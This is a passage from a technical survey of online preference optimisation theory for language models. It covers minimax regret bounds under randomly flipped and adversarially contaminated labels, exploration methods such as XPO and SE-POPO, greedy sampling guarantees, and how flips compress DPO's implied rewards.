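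A fixed reference policy can also keep the trained policy itself from improving. Li and Yan construct a case with one terrible response and two good ones, whose rewards are $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max} - 2$. The reference policy nearly always gives the terrible response. With $r_{\max} = 10$, the best response loses to it once in about 22,000 comparisons and the second-best once in about 3,000, so the labels give almost no information about which good response is better. In a direct comparison, the best response would beat the second-best 88% of the time. Li and Yan prove that a family of algorithms with an exploration bonus then has at least a 1 in 64 chance of keeping a gap of 0.01 or more for thousands of rounds. In this case even the one-sided regret grows linearly over that period.

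### What a minimax lower bound means

A minimax lower bound applies to every algorithm at once. For regret, the quantity to bound is

$$R^*(T) = \inf_{\text{algorithms}} \; \sup_{\text{problems}} \; \mathbb{E}\big(\mathrm{Reg}(T)\big).$$

If $R^*(T)$ is at least 32, then for every algorithm there is a problem in the class on which its expected regret is at least 32, or below 32 by an arbitrarily small amount. This problem may differ between algorithms. An algorithm that always answers A has no regret when A is best, so the definition compares algorithms by the expected regret of each on its worst problem.

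The bound applies to the worst case, so a good algorithm may do far better than the minimax rate when one response is clearly better. Theorists also usually drop constant factors, so a bound "of order $\sqrt{T}$" describes how regret grows but cannot predict the regret of a particular run.

With contaminated labels, the supremum also covers the unknown bad distributions. Zhou and Zhang use "clean regret", which is measured on uncorrupted rewards even though the algorithm observes only corrupted ones. Otherwise an algorithm could score well by optimising for the bad labels.

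A class of problems is at least as hard as any subset of it, so we can prove a lower bound by finding two problems in the class that have different answers but produce similar data.

### Two worlds under random flips

A learner receives $n$ labels comparing responses A and B and must decide which response is better. A beats B with probability $\tfrac12 + D$ in World 1 and $\tfrac12 - D$ in World 2. By symmetry, the best rule is to follow the majority of the labels.

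With labels coded +1 and -1, the average label is $2D$ in World 1 and $-2D$ in World 2, and chance moves it by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The learner can tell the worlds apart only when $2D$ is clearly larger than $1/\sqrt{n}$, which takes a number of labels of order $1/D^2$. A general result, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, makes this rigorous for every decision rule:

$$P_1(\text{wrong}) + P_2(\text{wrong}) \;\ge\; \tfrac12\, e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = 2D \log\frac{1+2D}{1-2D} \approx 8D^2.$$

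KL is the divergence between the distributions of a single label in the two worlds. The total chance of error stays large until $n$ is comparable to $1/D^2$.

Random flips at rate $p$ replace $D$ with $(1-2p)D = D/c$, so the number of labels needed grows to order $c^2/D^2$. For a 55% preference, majority voting on clean labels needs about 270 labels to bring the error down to 5%. At $p = 0.3$ the preference appears as 52%, and the same reliability takes about 1,690 labels, close to $c^2 = 6.25$ times as many. Any method therefore needs this factor of $c^2$ more labels, even if it does not multiply noisy averages by $c$. With $n$ labels, no method can reliably settle preferences with $D$ much below $c/\sqrt{n}$.

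The same argument gives a lower bound on regret, because an adversarially chosen problem can have a $D$ that is too small to detect during the run. With $T$ = 10,000 clean labels and $D = 0.005$, the true preference is 50.5% and the reward difference is 0.02. The majority is wrong with probability 16% at the end of the run, and more often before that. Averaged over the two worlds, the learner therefore gives the worse response in at least 16% of rounds, and its plain regret is at least 32. With flips at $p = 0.3$, a true preference of 51.25% produces the same labels, but the reward difference is 0.05 and the regret is at least 79. In general, plain regret has a lower bound of order $c\sqrt{T}$.

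Splitting probability between similar responses adds less regret under the regularised objective than under the plain one, because the best regularised policy also splits its probability. In the clean example with $\beta = 0.1$, that policy favours the better response by odds of only 1.22 to 1, so an even split has a regularised gap of 0.0005, compared with a plain gap of 0.01.

Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound for learning from a fixed dataset of $n$ randomly flipped labels that shows this saving. If we leave out the terms for the size of the reward class and the coverage of the dataset, the regularised gap is at least of order

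$$\min\left\{ \frac{c^2}{\beta n},\; \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}} \right\}.$$

Their bound has $1/(e^\varepsilon - 1)$, which equals $pc$, where this bound has $c$. The two agree up to a constant when the flip rate is substantial, but theirs vanishes as $p$ approaches zero. The first term is smaller when $n$ exceeds $c^2/\beta^2$, which is 625 labels at $p = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$ if constants are ignored. To reach a target gap $g$, a learner needs about $c^2/(\beta g)$ labels when the first term is smaller and $c^2/g^2$ otherwise, so flips multiply the number of labels by $c^2$ in both cases.

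### A difference that no amount of data reveals

As with the 55% and 45% preferences earlier, contamination can make the two worlds produce identical data. To find the largest difference it can hide, let every bad label favour B in World 1 and A in World 2. The observed win rate of A is then $(1-\alpha)(\tfrac12 + D)$ in World 1, and this equals exactly 50% when

$$D = \frac{\alpha}{2(1-\alpha)}.$$

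At $\alpha = 0.1$ this gives $D = 0.056$. A true win rate of 55.6% and one of 44.4% then both appear as 50%.

Li, Berrett and Yu (2022) treat the general case in *On robustness and local differential privacy*. Contamination at rate $\alpha$ can make two clean distributions look identical whenever their total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event, is at most $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. For the two worlds this distance is $2D$, which gives the formula above. At $\alpha = 1/2$ the limit is 1, so contamination can hide even a unanimous preference, which is why theorists assume $\alpha < 1/2$.

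Since the learner cannot tell the worlds apart, it behaves in the same way in both. In at least one of them it gives the worse response at least half the time. At the undetectable margin, the reward difference is $\log\frac{1}{1-2\alpha}$, so the plain loss per round is at least

$$\tfrac12 \log \frac{1}{1-2\alpha} \approx \alpha.$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$ the loss is 0.11 per round, or about 1,100 over 10,000 rounds and 110,000 over a million. The lower bound for flips at $p = 0.3$ grows only from 79 to about 790 over the same range.

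The KL penalty lowers this floor but doesn't remove it. If the reference policy splits evenly, the learner's best policy against both worlds is also to split evenly. Its regularised gap is 0.052 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.006 at $\beta = 1$. When $\alpha$ is small compared with $\beta$, the floor is about $\alpha^2/(2\beta)$.

Contamination also increases the number of labels needed to learn preferences that are still detectable. A 60% preference can appear as 54%, which raises the number of labels needed for a 5% error from about 65 to about 420. Li and colleagues show that the number of labels grows with the inverse square of the amount by which the total variation distance exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. A preference just above the undetectable margin is therefore learnable in principle but may require far more labels than is practical to collect.

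### Why the order of flips and contamination matters

Random flips that come before contamination have already reduced $D$ to $D/c$, so contamination can erase any preference with

$$D \le \frac{c\,\alpha}{2(1-\alpha)}.$$

At $p = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the undetectable margin rises from 0.056 to 0.139, so a 63.9% preference can look like an even split. The unavoidable plain loss per round rises from 0.11 to 0.29.

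If the flips come after contamination, the margin stays at 0.056. Flips with $p < \tfrac12$ leave identical distributions identical, and they make different distributions harder to tell apart but never identical. Li and colleagues study this order and find that the error in their estimation problems separates into a privacy term and a contamination term, the larger of which determines the overall error.

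The table applies these calculations to a 65% preference with $p = 0.3$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and bad labels that always favour the worse response. The last column gives the strongest preference that contamination can hide completely.

| Noise | 65% appears as | Labels for a 5% error | Can hide up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 27 | – |
| Flips only | 56.0% | 185 | – |
| Contamination only | 58.5% | 91 | 55.6% |
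| Contamination, then flips | 53.4% | 580 | 55.6% |
| Flips, then contamination | 50.4% | 42,000 | 63.9% |

The last two rows have the same amounts of noise, but the number of labels differs by a factor of more than 70. When the flips come first, the 65% preference is barely outside the undetectable range.

If each label is flipped with probability $p = 0.3$, contaminating 29% of the labels afterwards is enough to hide even a unanimous preference. At a privacy level of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, contaminating less than 5% is enough.

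### Zhou and Zhang's bounds

Zhou and Zhang turn this reasoning into minimax rates. They first study the estimation of a mean from $n$ values that have gone through both a privacy mechanism and contamination. For bounded values such as preference labels, and in the notation used here, the smallest achievable worst-case errors have the orders

$$\text{contamination first: } \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}} + \alpha, \qquad\qquad \text{privacy first: } \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}} + c\,\alpha.$$

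Weng and colleagues state the results in this form. The original has $1/\varepsilon$ in place of $c$, but the order is the same because Zhou and Zhang assume $\varepsilon \le 1$, and in that range $c$ lies between $2/\varepsilon$ and $2.17/\varepsilon$. Only the first term shrinks as data accumulates.

The proof handles the two terms separately. Without contamination, privacy noise brings the distributions in the two worlds closer together, and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality then gives the term $c/\sqrt{n}$. For the second term, Zhou and Zhang use contamination's ability to hide a total variation distance of order $\alpha$. Any $\varepsilon$-locally private mechanism shrinks the total variation distance between two distributions by a factor of order $\varepsilon$. If labels are privatised before they are contaminated, the clean distributions can therefore start about $1/\varepsilon$ times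 further apart and still end up indistinguishable. Because this holds for all such mechanisms, replacing random flips with another locally private mechanism would not improve the rates.

The extra factor depends partly on the labels being bounded. Zhou and Zhang also allow heavy-tailed values, where extremes are fairly common, and assume only that the $k$-th moment is bounded. The floor then has order $\alpha^{1-1/k}$ or $(\alpha/\varepsilon)^{1-1/k}$. With $k = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the first is 0.1 instead of 0.01. Labels of +1 and -1 avoid this larger floor, but unbounded numerical scores might not.

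For a bandit with $K$ actions and bounded rewards, the best achievable clean regret has the following orders, up to logarithmic factors:

$$\text{contamination first: } c\sqrt{KT} + \alpha T, \qquad\qquad \text{privacy first: } c\sqrt{KT} + c\,\alpha T.$$

Zhou and Zhang also give algorithms that achieve these rates. With ten actions, a million rounds, $p = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, and ignoring constants, the random flips add about 7,900 to the regret. Contamination adds 10,000 if it happens before the flips and 25,000 if it happens after them. In a run 100 times as long, the regret from flips is ten times as large and the regret from contamination is 100 times as large, so in a long enough run even rare contamination adds more regret than frequent random flips. If an adversary is limited to $C$ flips, the corresponding term grows with $C$ rather than with the length of the run.

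Weng and colleagues extend these bounds to preference learning by arguing that a learner who sees only comparisons has less information than one who sees rewards. They note, however, that the bandit bounds concern plain reward, whereas guarantees for online preference optimisation usually concern the regularised objective. The two objectives nearly coincide when $\beta$ is small, so the bounds still limit what an algorithm can achieve, but faster rates are possible when $\beta$ is large. The two-world calculation supports both points, since the floor under contamination is about $\alpha$ for plain reward but only about $\alpha^2/(2\beta)$ when the penalty is strong. It also starts from preference labels, so it does not depend on the comparison with bandits.

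### Earlier bounds for corrupt and private bandits

The factor $c^2$ appeared in work on bandits before anyone applied it to preference optimisation. Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann (2017), in *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy*, study a learner who earns one reward but observes another. A known function $g_a$ turns the mean reward $\mu_a$ of action $a$ into the mean of the feedback. For rewards of 0 or 1, every algorithm that performs reasonably on all problems has regret of at least about

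$$\log T \sum_{a \ne a^*} \frac{\mu_{a^*} - \mu_a}{d\big(g_a(\mu_a),\, g_a(\mu_{a^*})\big)}$$

in long runs, where $d$ is the KL divergence between two coin flips with the given probabilities. The denominator measures how different the feedback from action $a$ would look if $a$ were as good as the best action $a^*$.

Suppose two actions have mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.4. With clean feedback, the bound is about $2.5 \log T$. With random flips at $p = 0.3$, the feedback means are 0.54 and 0.46, and the bound rises to about $15.6 \log T$, again roughly $c^2$ times as large. The formula also covers feedback that cannot distinguish a poor action from an excellent one. If $g_a$ rises and then falls, the two can produce the same average feedback, which makes the denominator zero. Gajane and colleagues' algorithms therefore require $g_a$ to be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing.

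Ren, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Local Differential Privacy*, prove a bound for every $\varepsilon$-locally private algorithm:

$$\liminf_{T \to \infty} \frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{\log T} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{(e^{\varepsilon} - e^{-\varepsilon})^2} \sum_{a:\, \Delta_a > 0} \frac{1}{\Delta_a},$$

where $\Delta_a$ is the shortfall of action $a$ in mean reward. For small $\varepsilon$, the factor in front is about $1/(4\varepsilon^2)$. One of their algorithms, which randomises each reward into a 0 or a 1, has regret of about $8c^2 \log T / \Delta_a$ per inferior action. Ren and colleagues describe the two as matching up to a constant, but the constant is large: for small $\varepsilon$ the upper bound is about 128 times the lower one.

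These results multiply regret by $c^2$ because they hold the shortfall $\Delta$ fixed, whereas the minimax bounds multiply it by $c$ because they let the shortfall vary with the length of the run. With a fixed shortfall, the learner needs about $c^2/\Delta^2$ trials to rule out a bad action, and each trial adds $\Delta$ to the regret, so the total is about $c^2/\Delta$. In the minimax case, the worst shortfall is about $c/\sqrt{T}$, since a smaller one adds less regret per mistake and a larger one is easier to detect. At that value, $c^2/\Delta$ equals $c\sqrt{T}$. Ren and colleagues cite an earlier minimax bound of order $\sqrt{KT}/\varepsilon$.

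Much of the regret that privacy adds comes from randomising each answer before anyone sees it. Zhou and Zhang contrast their result with an earlier lower bound for a trusted collector, who sees the raw rewards and protects privacy only in what the algorithm reveals. For bounded rewards without contamination, that bound has order $\sqrt{KT} + K/\varepsilon$. With ten actions, a million rounds and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, its two terms are about 3,200 and 100, while the corresponding figure under local privacy is about 32,000.

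## What online preference optimisation achieves without added noise

Lower bounds limit how well any algorithm can perform, but they do not show that a practical one comes close to that limit. To measure how much wrong labels hurt performance, we also need to know what practical algorithms achieve with uncorrupted labels, when the only randomness comes from the Bradley-Terry model. Even then, performance depends heavily on which responses the algorithm compares.

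### How online DPO can miss a good response

Online DPO draws both responses from the current policy, and nothing in the procedure favours unfamiliar ones. Xie and colleagues proved that it can fail whenever $\beta$ is below $\log(2)/8$, or about 0.087. For every such $\beta$ there is a problem with one prompt and two responses on which, with a probability that does not shrink as $\beta$ does, every policy in the run has a regularised gap of at least 1/8 as long as

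$$T \le \tfrac12\, e^{1/(8\beta)}.$$

At $\beta = 0.01$ this allows about 134,000 rounds without success.

For example, suppose $\beta = 0.01$, the good response has a reward 1 higher than the bad one, and the reference policy gives the good response with probability $e^{-12.5}$, about once in 268,000 attempts. If the policy stays at the reference and samples two responses per round, there is still a 37% chance that the good response has not appeared after 134,000 rounds. Until it appears, every pair consists of the bad response twice. The implied reward difference between a response and itself is zero, so the DPO loss is $\log 2$ per pair for every policy, and the labels provide no training signal for moving away from the reference. The policy that maximises the regularised objective gives the good response almost every time, and the reference policy scores 0.875 lower on that objective.

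More accurate labels would not help, because the labeller never sees the good response. Xie and colleagues note that the same argument applies to offline DPO and to iterative DPO with large batches. The algorithm here fails even though it samples fresh responses every round, so this problem is separate from the advantage of online over offline training.

### Exploratory Preference Optimisation

Exploratory Preference Optimisation (XPO) adds one term to the loss and changes the source of the second response. Otherwise it follows the online protocol, starting from $\pi_1 = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ with no data. The rival response $b_t$ always comes from the reference policy. After each label, the next policy $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy in the class $\Pi$ that minimises

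$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \pi(b_i \mid x_i) \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \sigma\big(y_i\, h_\pi(x_i,a_i,b_i)\big).$$

After $T$ rounds, XPO returns the policy from the run with the highest regularised objective, which a developer can estimate on validation data.

The first sum is the log-probability of the reference policy's responses, multiplied by a bonus strength $\lambda > 0$. Minimising it moves probability from those responses to others. The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss.

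This is a form of optimism, a standard principle in reinforcement learning. An optimistic learner acts on the most favourable view of the world that the data allow. If that view is right, the learner earns a high reward, and if it is wrong, the outcome corrects it. To see where optimism enters XPO, recall that any policy $\pi$ is the best regularised policy for some reward, namely

$$r_\pi(x,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)} + v_\pi(x).$$

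The labels leave $v_\pi(x)$ free, so choose it to make the reference policy's average reward under $r_\pi$ zero. Then $v_\pi(x)$ is the highest regularised objective that any policy could reach at this prompt if $r_\pi$ were the true reward. Averaging the formula over the reference policy's responses gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{b \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}} \log \pi(b \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x) - \frac{v_\pi(x)}{\beta}.$$

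Lowering the left side therefore raises $v_\pi(x)$. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, XPO picks the one that implies the largest improvement over the reference policy.

In the example with two responses, the first pair is almost certainly two copies of the bad response. The DPO loss is then the same for every policy, so the added term alone determines the next policy, which gives the good response nearly all the probability. From then on, the labeller compares the good response with the bad one. If the untried response had been worse, training on the labels would have lowered its probability again.

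The source of the second response matters as much as the bonus. Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both responses from the current policy can stop exploration when $\beta$ is small, even if the reference policy covers every response well. Li and Yan construct such a case for VPO, a related algorithm that has an optimistic bonus but draws both responses this way. There are three possible responses, one with reward 1 and two with reward 0, and the reference policy gives each equally often. VPO measures its bonus against a fixed policy, which in this case usually gives the best response.

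With probability 4/9, the first pair leaves out the best response. The learner has not yet compared the other two with it, so the most optimistic reward ranks it last, and the next policy gives it a probability of at most $e^{-r_{\max}/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward the learner considers possible. Later rounds compare the two bad responses with each other, which does not correct the mistake. For any bonus strength, the gap stays above 1/2 for $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds with probability at least 16%. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is about 11,000 rounds. XPO avoids this problem because its bonus is based on improvement over the reference policy's responses, and its comparisons measure that improvement.

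### Coverability and the guarantee for XPO

How long exploration takes depends on how many different responses the policies in $\Pi$ might favour. Coverability measures this. For a single prompt it is

$$C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi) = \inf_{\mu}\; \sup_{a}\; \sup_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)},$$

where $\mu$ ranges over all distributions on responses. If coverability is 10, some fixed distribution gives every response at least a tenth of the probability that any policy in the class gives it. The best $\mu$ is proportional to the largest probability each response receives from any policy, so coverability equals the sum of those largest probabilities. It is 1 for a class with a single policy and at most $K$ when there are $K$ responses.

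The algorithm doesn't require $\mu$ as an input, and $\mu$ need not resemble the reference policy. In the failure example, the reference policy covers the good response only up to a factor of 268,000, but coverability is at most 2. For text, bounding coverability by the number of possible responses gives a value too large to be useful: about $10^{470}$ for 100-token responses with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The guarantee is useful only if the policies in the class are similar enough, or spread their probability widely enough, to make coverability far smaller.

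Xie and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and a suitable $\lambda$, the policy $\hat\pi$ that XPO returns satisfies

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; (V_{\max} + R_{\max})\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)\, \log(|\Pi|\,T/\delta)\, \log^2 T}{T}},$$

where $\lesssim$ hides a numerical constant and the gap is that of the regularised objective. Rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The number $V_{\max}$ bounds $\beta\,|\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})|$ for every policy in the class, and is usually no larger than about $R_{\max}$. The size of the class, $|\Pi|$, enters only through its logarithm. The theorem assumes that $\Pi$ contains the best regularised policy and that the algorithm finds the exact minimiser of the modified loss in every round. The second assumption is demanding, because the added term makes the problem non-convex and probably harder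 to solve as $\beta$ approaches zero.

The proof starts from an exact identity for the gap of any policy $\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{b \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(\beta \log \pi(b) - \beta \log \pi^*(b)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\, b \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(h_\pi(a,b) - (r(a) - r(b))\big).$$

The bonus keeps the first term small. The second term is the error in the implied reward differences on fresh pairs. The log loss controls that error only on pairs from earlier rounds. Coverability relates the error on fresh pairs to the error on earlier ones, because it limits how often a new policy can concentrate on responses that earlier policies rarely produced.

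The dependence on $T$ matches the lower bound for plain reward, and $e^{1/\beta}$ does not appear. Letting $\beta$ shrink as $T$ grows therefore also gives a guarantee for plain reward. Versions of XPO for flipped or contaminated labels keep the same loop but change the loss.

### The cost of a wide reward range

The number of labels needed depends most heavily on the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ and grows with its square. For a reward range of 5, the factor is about 22,000 and its square is about 485 million. For a range of 1, the two figures are 7.4 and 55. A range of 5 is not extreme, since the best response then beats the worst in 99.3% of comparisons. A question with one correct answer could easily produce a wider range.

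Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the factor to the flat ends of the sigmoid. Labels are used to estimate preference probabilities, and dividing the error in a probability by the sigmoid's slope gives the approximate error in the reward difference. When the rewards are equal, the slope is 1/4, so a probability error of 0.1 percentage points becomes an error of 0.004 in the reward difference. When the rewards differ by 5, the slope is about 1/150, and the same probability error becomes 0.15. This explains a factor of roughly $e^{R_{\max}}$, so part of the $e^{2R_{\max}}$ in the theorem may come from the method of proof.

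Xie and colleagues called exponential dependence on the reward range an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model and noted that every earlier guarantee had it. Some exponential dependence does occur for algorithms that always take the second response from a fixed reference policy. In Li and Yan's case of one terrible response and two good ones, described earlier, the period without progress can last for $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}}$ rounds.

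Chen and colleagues showed that replacing the weak opponent removes the exponential factor. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, divides training into about $R_{\max}$ stages. Within a stage, the second response always comes from the same sampler, and the bonus favours a high estimated probability of beating that sampler rather than a high estimated reward. At the end of the stage, a random mixture of its policies becomes the sampler for the next stage.

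Suppose the first sampler's responses are 5 below the best in reward, and each stage finds a response whose win rate against the current sampler is 5 percentage points below that of the best response. In the first stage, the best response wins 99.3% of the time and the new one 94.3%, which leaves the new one 2.2 below the best in reward. If the opponent never changed, the same shortfall in win rate could still leave a gap of 2.2 in every later stage. Using each new response as the next opponent reduces the gap to 0.46 in the second stage and about 0.2 in the third. Once the opponent is nearly as good as the policy in training, a small shortfall in win rate means a small gap in reward. Specifically, if a response is at most 1 better in reward than the opponent, its reward is below that of the best response by at most $20R_{\max}$ times its shortfall in win rate.

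To reach a plain reward gap of $g$, SE-POPO needs a number of labels of order

$$\frac{d\, R_{\max}^7}{g^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. For a range of 5, $R_{\max}^7$ is about 78,000, compared with 485 million for the exponential factor in XPO's label count. This result has its own conditions. The main theorem assumes that preference probabilities are linear in $d$ known features, and $\beta$ must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$, so it does not cover a fixed KL penalty.

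Li and Yan keep $\beta$ fixed. Their algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy and measures optimism relative to the latest policy, so the standard of comparison improves every round. If the reference policy does not too strongly favour responses that people clearly dislike, regret grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$ and depends polynomially on the reward range. The exponent is 0.502 at $\beta = 0.01$ and 0.667 at $\beta = 1$. Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential factor necessarily makes regret grow faster with $T$, but they have not proved it. Their analysis covers a single prompt, and its bound is polynomial in the number of possible responses, which is extremely large for text.

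Experiments with language models give only weak support for exploration bonuses. Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds. XPO scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2% on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, while the same procedure without the bonus scored 27.3% and 24.9%. They caution that separate training runs can differ by 3 to 4 points. In a similar set-up, Chen and colleagues measured 40.1% on AlpacaEval 2 for SE-POPO, 38.2% for XPO and 36.1% for iterative DPO. But on held-out prompts from the training distribution, judged by the same model as in training, their win rates were 73.3%, 73.0% and 72.4% respectively.

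Chen and colleagues also tested the choice of opponent separately, using iterative DPO without a bonus. After three rounds, the win rate against the starting model was 91.2% when both responses came from the latest policy and 89.4% when one came from the starting model. With the starting model as the opponent, the distribution of rewards hardly changed between the second and third rounds, as the theory predicts when the opponent nearly always loses.

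### Faster rates under a fixed KL penalty

With $\beta$ fixed, regret can be much smaller because the regularised gap is quadratic in the reward error. After $t$ useful comparisons, the error in an estimated reward difference is about $1/\sqrt{t}$, so the gap is about $1/(\beta t)$. Summing over $T$ rounds gives regret of order $(\log T)/\beta$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* shows that this rate does not require a bonus. Each round, the algorithm fits a reward to the labels by maximum likelihood, adopts the best regularised policy for that reward, and compares a response from this policy with one from the reference policy. "Greedy" here means that the algorithm trusts its current estimate. The policy itself remains random. For rewards between 0 and 1, the regularised regret is of order

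$$e^{1/\beta}\; d\; \log(N T/\delta),$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $d$ is the eluder dimension, which measures how often a new pair can differ substantially from all earlier ones.

Greedy sampling works because the KL penalty forces exploration. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy that could be optimal gives each response between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ times its probability under the reference policy. At $\beta = 1$, a response therefore keeps at least about 37% of its reference probability even if early labels make it look bad, so the policy continues to produce it and later labels can correct the estimate of its reward. In simulations with six responses and $\beta = 1$, greedy sampling had only slightly more regret than algorithms with an exploration bonus.

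The fast rate does not depend on special properties of the KL divergence. In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) prove a regret bound of order $(d^4/\beta)\log^2 T$ for greedy sampling with any strongly convex penalty. Here $d$ is now the number of features that describe a response. Their model also allows intransitive preferences, so regret measures how far a policy's regularised win rate against its strongest opponent falls below one half. The bound grows only linearly in $1/\beta$, but it also contains a factor $1/C_{\min}$, where $C_{\min}$ measures how well the available responses cover the feature space.

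Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, goes further and proves that the total "temperature-zero regret" of greedy learning stays bounded however long the run. Unlike regularised regret, this measure counts only the reward lost by choosing the response with the highest fitted reward, so it stops growing once that response is the right one, even if the probabilities of other responses are still wrong. The result also applies to online DPO when both responses come from the current policy. Total regularised regret cannot be bounded in general, because the lower bound of Ji and colleagues for bandits grows with $\log T$ even when the learner sees rewards directly.

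Kang's strongest assumption is that in every candidate reward function, the best response beats all others by a fixed margin. This excludes the near-ties that produce the $\sqrt{T}$ lower bound for plain regret. In a simulation with six responses, the temperature-zero regret per round fell almost to zero well before round 100. The simulation did not fully meet the theorem's assumption, because although the true reward had a margin of at least 0.27, one candidate reward function tied all six responses.

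### Why greedy sampling does not contradict the failure proof

Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO can fail for exponentially many rounds, while Kang and *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* prove that similar algorithms without a bonus succeed quickly. Part of the explanation is that a strong penalty (a large $\beta$) makes missing the good response almost irrelevant to the regularised objective. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives the good response once in 268,000 attempts. Never finding it lowers the objective by 0.875 at $\beta = 0.01$ and by 0.055 at $\beta = 0.08$. At $\beta = 1$ the reduction is only about 0.000003, because even the best regularised policy then gives the good response less than once in 98,000 attempts.

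The factor $e^{1/\beta}$ does not affect the rate in $T$, but it determines how large $T$ must be before the guarantee is informative. The table compares this factor with the number of rounds for which the failure proof applies.

| $\beta$ | Rounds covered by the failure proof | Factor $e^{1/\beta}$ in the greedy bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | none | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 6 | $4.9 \times 10^{8}$ |
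| 0.02 | 259 | $5.2 \times 10^{21}$ |
| 0.01 | 134,000 | $2.7 \times 10^{43}$ |

The results never conflict, because the greedy bound allows large regret for far longer than the failure proof requires. Kang's constant is even larger. For pairwise comparisons it grows as $e^{8B/\beta}$, where $B$ bounds the size of the rewards after centring. With $B = 1$, this is about 3,000 at $\beta = 1$ and $5.5 \times 10^{34}$ at $\beta = 0.1$. Kang's simulations used $\beta$ between 1/3 and 1, which is outside the range in which online DPO can fail. The simulations of greedy sampling did not test that range either.

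For the small values of $\beta$ used to train language models, the theory leaves a wide gap between the failure proof and the guarantees. At $\beta = 0.02$, the failure proof covers only 259 rounds, and the greedy bound is not informative for any realistic number of rounds. XPO's guarantee has no $e^{1/\beta}$ factor, but its other factors are large. For a class of two policies with $R_{\max} = V_{\max} = 1$, $C_{\text{cov}} = 2$, $\delta = 0.05$ and the hidden constant set to 1, the bound falls below 1/8 only after about 240 million rounds. The failure proof for online DPO covers that many rounds only when $\beta$ is below about 0.006. XPO tries the good response almost at once in the example, so its bound is very loose there.

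In practice, the result depends largely on whether the reference policy already produces good responses often enough. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies batched online DPO without a bonus, for policies described by a linear function of known features. If each batch is larger than a threshold set by how well nearby policies cover the best one, the first update moves the policy to a region with better coverage. The next batch is then more informative, and the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

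This result concerns the number of rounds, not labels, and settling a preference of $\tfrac12 + D$ still takes about $1/D^2$ labels. It is consistent with the failure proof, which concerns the labels needed before the first useful update. The threshold can grow exponentially in $1/\beta$ in the worst case. In the two-response example, the first batch would need several hundred thousand samples to be likely to include the good response even once.

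## Correcting for random flips at a known rate

The guarantees for XPO and greedy sampling assume clean labels. If each label is flipped at random with a known probability $p$, the training loop needs little change beyond a corrected loss. There are two natural ways to correct the log loss, and until recently theorists believed that one of them needed more data than necessary.

### What plain DPO learns from flipped labels

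Suppose every pair has many labels and the policy is flexible enough to fit each pair separately. Minimising the DPO loss then matches the predicted preference to the observed frequency. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) show in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* that the implied reward difference $h$ becomes the log-odds of the observed preference $\tilde q$. This difference has the right sign, so plain DPO still ranks the two responses correctly, but flips make it smaller. At $p = 0.3$, the difference of 2.20 in the running example shrinks to 0.66, and no pair can have a difference larger than 0.85 in size.

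DPO multiplies the reference policy's odds by $e^{h/\beta}$, so compressed differences keep the trained policy too close to the reference. Whether this matters depends on the starting point. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the difference of 2.20, the policy trained on flipped labels still favours the better response by about 760 to 1 if the reference policy gives both responses equally often. If the reference policy gives the better response only once in 10,000 attempts, the trained policy gives it almost every time with clean labels but only 7% of the time with flipped labels. Collecting more labels with the same flip rate does not raise that figure.

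For small reward differences, flips act like a stronger KL penalty, because dividing the reward difference by $c$ has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by $c$. At $p = 0.3$, a developer could therefore compensate by lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.04. This fails for large differences, because it raises the cap only from 0.85 to 2.12.

The compression is far worse between two good responses that are each compared only with a weak one. This can happen in XPO, where the second response always comes from the reference policy. Suppose the rewards of A and D are 5 and 3 higher than that of a weak response C. With $p = 0.3$, A appears to beat C 69.7% of the time and D appears to do so 68.1% of the time, so the fitted gap between A and D is 0.08 instead of 2.

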